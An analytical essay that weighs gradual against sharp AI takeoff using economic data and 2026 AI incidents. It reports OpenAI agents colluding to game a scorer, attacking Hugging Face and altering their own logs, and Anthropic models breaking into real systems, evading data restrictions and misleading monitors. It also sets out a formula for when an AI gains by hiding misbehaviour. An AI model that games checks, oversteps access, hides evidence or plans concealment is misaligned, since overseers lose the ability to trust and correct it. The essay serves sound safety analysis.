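In the discussion reproduced under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed a bet with Yudkowsky on whether growth would exceed 10% for four consecutive years before 2045. The growth would count only if both felt automation was the cause. Christiano gave this a 25% chance. Yudkowsky would win once the end looked too close for four such years to happen, for example if a year of 50% growth followed a year of less than 10%.

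This rule is harder to trigger than the original criterion. In the economy where AI output triples each year, growth is already 20% the year before it reaches 50%, so Yudkowsky would not win. If human output stays fixed, he would win only if AI output multiplied by more than about 5.5 each year.

The rule also shows why a bet like this can't give much warning. If AI output grew eightfold every year, the economy would grow by about 7% in one year and 50% in the next. The first one-year doubling would begin more than seven months before the end of the 50% year, and statisticians would need time after that year ended to publish the figures. Christiano called such a late payout unsatisfying.

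Some evidence for gradualism would come earlier, because the first year of 10% growth would be visible before a four-year doubling finished. Yudkowsky said that if AI in use everywhere clearly caused such a year, that would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, though his own model did not rule it out. He excluded growth that was only a recovery from a pandemic.

A bet made in August 2026 deals with that problem. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if real output per person in the United States reaches at least 15% above its previous peak by the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession does not count. AIs are not counted in the population, so adding them cannot lower the figure. The three staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll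 and Andrew Ho, so they break even on average if their probability of winning is 20%.

The bet is clearer than Christiano's proposal and could pay out years earlier, but it isn't designed to separate the two kinds of takeoff. Under the same simple model of world output, a year of 15% growth would end about 15 months before the first one-year doubling began if AI output tripled annually, and almost exactly when the doubling began if AI output grew eightfold annually. MacAskill's side would win in both cases. The bet also concerns growth rather than danger, and the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study mostly expected to learn little about the risk of catastrophe from economic growth.

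### Growth and productivity in 2026

According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects world output to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. At 3.2%, output doubles in 22 years. If a sharp-threshold proponent had given ordinary growth in 2026 a probability of 97% and a gradualist 90%, observing it would provide about 0.1 bits of evidence for the sharp threshold. The test bears mainly on claim A, since a long period of unusually fast growth would suggest that AI had passed through intermediate levels of ability.

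The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. Fewer than 10% of individuals use it intensively at work every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their work around it. Even 0.6 points would raise world economic growth only to 3.8% a year, at which rate output would double in just under 19 years.

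Slow adoption fits both Yudkowsky's expectations and the early part of a smooth exponential curve. In the economy where AI output triples every year, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to growth about six years before the first one-year doubling begins. If AI output grows eightfold every year, the gap is less than three years. A small contribution today is also compatible with AI never having a much larger effect, so the productivity estimate provides almost no evidence about claim A or claim B.

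### Investment, revenue and the price of computing power

Investment has had a clearer effect so far. The OECD says the worldwide boom in AI investment has increased growth, and the IMF likewise says in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) that AI-driven demand is lifting countries in the technology supply chain. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI it runs is useful, so this growth is not evidence that AI is automating the economy.

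Heavy investment matters more for claim A, because Christiano's case against jumps applies to crowded fields. The speed of investment growth also matters. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky answers that the dangerous prototype may come from a corner of the field where few people have invested, and that a large total for the whole field would not show this.

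Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful, because customers have to pay for the product. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026, though Todd doubted this pace could last, because the company would run out of computing power.

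Much of the apparent break in the trend comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. If OpenAI's grows 3.5 times a year and Anthropic's ten times, a year in which their combined revenue grows 4.7 times is followed by one in which it grows about six times. This acceleration occurs because Anthropic makes up more of the total in the second year. Todd expected the combined growth rate to fall if Anthropic slowed to OpenAI's pace once it had caught up.

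These figures show faster growth than Christiano expected in at least one important market. In 2021 he guessed that revenue from AI coding assistants would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky made no firm forecast. He thought the assistants might stagnate for five years or spread rapidly after a great leap, but said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated industry such as coding.

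Rapid revenue growth gives the gradualist model some support because it shows that AI can be valuable well before it is able to take over. If a gradualist had given several years of at least threefold growth a 50% probability and a sharp-threshold proponent had given it 35%, observing that growth would provide about half a bit of evidence for gradualism. This bears on claim A, and slightly on claim B, since paying customers find faults that developers can correct. But if revenue were a good guide to AI output and kept growing this fast until AI dominated the economy, the takeoff would count as fast under the strict four-year test. This growth therefore supports Christiano's general view but makes his specific forecast less likely.

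The price of computing power may respond sooner than economic output. If AI could do the work of a skilled person, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips it runs on. Todd puts the rent of a leading AI chip at about $2 an hour and thinks it could rise towards $50, a typical American white-collar wage, if AI became a true substitute for remote workers. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose 30% in the four months before he wrote. A temporary chip shortage could also raise rents, and a sustained rise would mainly show that valuable AI was close, without showing whether it would arrive smoothly.

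None of these figures is evidence for or against claim C, that alignment methods will fail after the threshold, because a company can earn a great deal from a model that would stop behaving well after a large gain in capability.

It would be more informative to see AI companies earn trillions of dollars a year while people could still correct their systems. Christiano expected that revenue would probably reach the trillions before the end, and Yudkowsky said that this picture sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. If a gradualist gave this outcome a 60% probability and a sharp-threshold proponent gave it 15%, seeing it would provide two bits of evidence for gradualism. It could also happen well before world output doubled in four years. However, Yudkowsky has since loosened his position somewhat by allowing that a trillion dollars might go into AI research before an unusual prototype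 ended the world.

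## Would smaller failures warn us before a large one?

Smaller failures have already happened. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real companies, and both developers then tightened their controls. Gradualists expect this pattern, but it also fits the sharp-threshold model, in which only AIs that plan ahead and expect to be caught would avoid visible failures. Better tests of the two models would measure how quickly people notice failures, and whether failures later stop because developers fixed them or because AIs learned to hide them.

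### How long partial power would last

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spend a long time in a position like Microsoft's, too strong for anyone to switch off easily and too weak to take over. They support this with the example of genetic engineering. If people made each generation smarter than the last, the enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else. But people could see problems in each generation and correct them in the next, so they would have more than one chance to get it right.

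The comparison depends on timing. A human generation lasts decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. Governments and rivals have also had about fifty years to learn how to deal with Microsoft.

Ege Erdil, one of the three who made the argument, expects a fairly long middle period. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent in that debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of such self-improvement before 2029 above 50%.

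Christiano now thinks the middle period could be nearly over. In 2021 he expected transformative AI in the 2030s. He now sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). So someone can accept that AI passes through a stage of partial power and still doubt that there will be time to learn much from it.

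### Why an AI might wait

Yudkowsky's argument about concealment can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose that success is worth V to an AI, that getting caught costs it L, and that continuing to behave well is worth W. If p is its chance of hiding everything, it gains by acting only when

pV − (1 − p)L > W, which means p > (W + L) / (V + L).

If V and L are both 100 and W is 98, the AI should act only when p is above 99%. W is high because an AI that waits may get a better opportunity later. The AI does nothing when p is 95%, but a rise from 98.9% to 99.1% is enough to make it act.

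The calculation applies only to an AI that understands its situation and cares about what happens later. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky also describes a weaker AI that only partly understands, and avoids some of the things its operators would object to. He expected the operators to be pleased with it. The two models therefore predict much the same thing until AIs plan well:

| Kind of AI | Gradualists expect | Yudkowsky's argument implies |
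|---|---|---|
| Does not plan to hide anything | Visible failures, which developers fix | Visible failures |
| Partly understands what operators object to | Fewer failures as training improves | Fewer failures, which operators mistake for success |
| Plans ahead and expects to be caught | Some failed attempts | No attempts |

The forecasts differ clearly only in the last row. A clumsy failure by today's AI is therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky, and a period of good behaviour is weak evidence for either side.

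### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

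Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They worked together on ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

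OpenAI's agents often recognised that the attack on Hugging Face had nothing to do with their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know the hacking was happening.

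Both sides can cite the HuggingFace hack as evidence for their view. A 2026 post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, titled *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls it "exactly what has been predicted" by people worried about AI. A gradualist can reply that the agents had partial power, misused it visibly and lost access to their target within days. If a gradualist had given serious but survivable failures a 95% probability and a sharp-threshold proponent had given them 80%, the incident would provide about a quarter of a bit of evidence for gradualism.

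METR found that agents had altered the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer and did not mention fooling people. They mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. They hid evidence from the one observer they expected to punish them, which fits the incentive Yudkowsky describes.

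But they didn't wait until they could hide everything, and the formula suggests why. An agent with an impossible task gains nothing from honest work and loses little if the scorer fails it for cheating, so W and L are both close to zero and almost any chance of success is enough to justify cheating. Its run will also end soon, so it has no later opportunity to wait for. The incident therefore doesn't show how an AI with something to lose would behave.

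The behavior of some agents at OpenAI weakens one objection to the concealment argument, Barak's doubt that a series of AIs would hide their intentions to benefit a successor. These agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something they themselves would not last long enough to use. Other agents pressed them to take that risk. This cooperation lasted only days and served a narrow aim.

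OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the safeguards, earlier incidents in training, and everything after 13 July. The investigators also didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, although that would matter most for predicting the next incident. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and could not rule out that they had missed more skilful alterations.

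### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic reported in September that four of its models had gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, then used what it obtained to get into a security company's database.

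Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that everything was a simulation, but later decided that this description was too generous. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the target was real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

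A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal effect on the outside world and were much less severe than the earlier ones.

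These look like the clumsy failures in the first row of the table. The models pursued the tasks they had been given and left transcripts that people could read, though people may not have read them in time.

### Months before anyone noticed

One of the four break-ins happened in January during a test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and staff found it in August while gathering material for METR. By contrast, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and the company had cut off their access by 13 July.

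The more obvious failure got the faster response, which came from the victim. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but we would expect this difference if people mostly notice failures that are too large to miss. That would be a problem for gradualism, which depends on people noticing the less obvious failures that come first.

The time it takes to detect a failure also has to be short compared with the time between model releases. By the time Anthropic found the January incident, it had released Opus 4.6 and five later models. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved, so finding the first incident promptly could well have prevented the other three.

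The gradualist model predicts that the time needed to find faults will fall faster than the time between model releases. If a company releases a model every two months and takes six months to find a fault, three more models may appear before anyone can correct it, whereas a fault found within two weeks may never reach the next model. If detection fell further behind releases, that would favour the sharp-threshold model, even if no AI were trying to hide anything.

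Monitoring shows some signs of improvement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, the new blocking monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the break-ins. However, another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted its reasoning that the targets were simulated. An AI can apparently mislead a monitor without any long-term plan to do so, because the monitor may accept the same bad reasoning that the AI acted on.

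### Severity and the repair of later models

Failures became more severe in 2026. Anthropic said the break-ins were worse than anything it had previously reported in its system cards, though not a new kind of misalignment. Each break-in involved a single agent, while the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds. Gradualists expect danger to rise this way before any catastrophe, but this rise is also consistent with Yudkowsky's argument if the AIs do not yet plan to hide.

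A rising number of incidents is harder to interpret than rising severity, because companies also run more agents, give them more access and search more thoroughly. Even the rate of incidents depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and found six of the seven runs involved in the break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Its widest search covered 481 million transcripts and found only the same seven, or about one in 69 million. The first rate is more relevant to tests in which a model might reach the internet, while the second includes a great many runs with no opportunity to do harm.

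A better test is whether fixes carry over to the next model. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is the kind of drop we would expect if a company is correcting its mistakes.

The result is encouraging, but Mythos 5 was unusually bad at this, so some of the improvement may only be a return to normal. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one. Anthropic did not find a single cause for the bad reasoning, but it found that more alignment training reduced it.

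New failures can also appear after developers fix known ones. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but in later tests models hid code changes and altered records. Gradualists can accept this if the new failures are milder or developers find them sooner. Their case would be much weaker if each fix removed only the kind of failure already in the tests while failures kept getting more severe.

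### If the incidents stop

If no serious incident comes to light in 2027 even though AI becomes much more capable, gradualists could credit better training, while sharp-threshold proponents could say that AIs had learned to wait. AIs may also have had fewer opportunities to cause harm. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that after the October disclosures, Anthropic cut off live web access in all its internal evaluations. That would lower the number of incidents even if the models' inclinations stayed the same.

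The explanations do have different consequences that people could check:

- If a repair is responsible, the failures it targeted should fall most, including in weaker models that receive the same training.
- If lack of access is responsible, the failures should return in simulations that restore the access.
- If concealment is responsible, many unrelated kinds of failure should disappear at about the same level of capability, even in models that developers did not repair.

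Companies run so many copies of a model that a patient AI would have to judge its chances correctly almost every time to avoid acting too early. If it acted too early in one run in a million, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would contain about 480 such attempts. Anthropic found no incidents as severe as the break-ins apart from the four it already knew about.

This is evidence against a large population of AIs that are waiting but make occasional mistakes, and much weaker evidence against AIs that wait more carefully. Copies of one model share their training, so they may all make the same judgement rather than 481 million independent ones. The search also began by picking out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. It might have missed an AI that could deceive its monitors.

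The forecasters in the 2023 study found the question about tests of dangerous abilities more useful than any other they shared. Such tests also make incidents easier to interpret. If failures stop while models still plan poorly, the cause is probably better training or tighter controls, but it would be alarming if they stopped just as tests showed that models could reliably deceive monitors.

### Was the world alarmed in time?

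Warnings help only if people respond to them. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted that incredibly powerful AI would arrive when strange things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky compared this with Covid. He wrote that people were alarmed, but regulators still moved slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He expected institutions to react to AI in their own way, without adopting the policies that worried people wanted.

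Christiano's prediction has held up fairly well. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh's newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), though the head of Nvidia had spoken against the idea. The White House also told AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic's October disclosure, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

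Yudkowsky's prediction about the quality of the response has also held up so far. The employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, because none existed. Companies were still developing more powerful models four months later.

The two predictions are compatible, since alarm and an inadequate response can occur together. Yudkowsky also said that he did not mean his comparison with Covid to be about takeoff speed. The alarm slightly favours gradualism, because he expected the years before the threshold to look fairly ordinary. If a gradualist had assigned an 80% probability to this much alarm before very powerful AI, and a sharp-threshold proponent 60%, the alarm would provide about 0.4 bits of evidence for gradualism. The weak response provides almost no evidence about which model is right, but it makes gradualism less comforting.

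### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic's training delay is the most concrete response so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) announced at the end of November that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay runs from November to January, for at least six weeks, to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

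Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. That is about 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

Other measures would have larger effects, according to models from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs:

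| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power | About a year until AI progress runs away |

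Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that the wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not an independent check. The estimate for limiting computing power comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) by Larsen and Dean, who think even a year would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

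The length of a delay doesn't fully measure Anthropic's response, because six weeks of alignment work before a model's training could matter more than six weeks afterwards, and a company that has delayed once may find it easier to do so again. Still, Amodei had hoped slowing down would gain a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the company's steps to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

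In 2021 Yudkowsky described a scenario in which operators notice an AI avoiding detection, become alarmed and stop to align it. He thought operators were unlikely to respond so responsibly, and expected that if they did, they would fail or someone else would carry on. The training delay resembles a small part of that scenario, but Amodei says no incident caused it, so it does not show that a company will stop when it sees a warning.

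Yudkowsky's other example, the attacks of 11 September 2001, allows a more hopeful conclusion than he intended. He used it to argue that a disaster may happen without a smaller version first, and that the reaction can be out of proportion even if there is one. By the same reasoning, governments that responded weakly to the incidents of 2026 might still respond strongly to a much more harmful one, provided people could still control AI afterwards.
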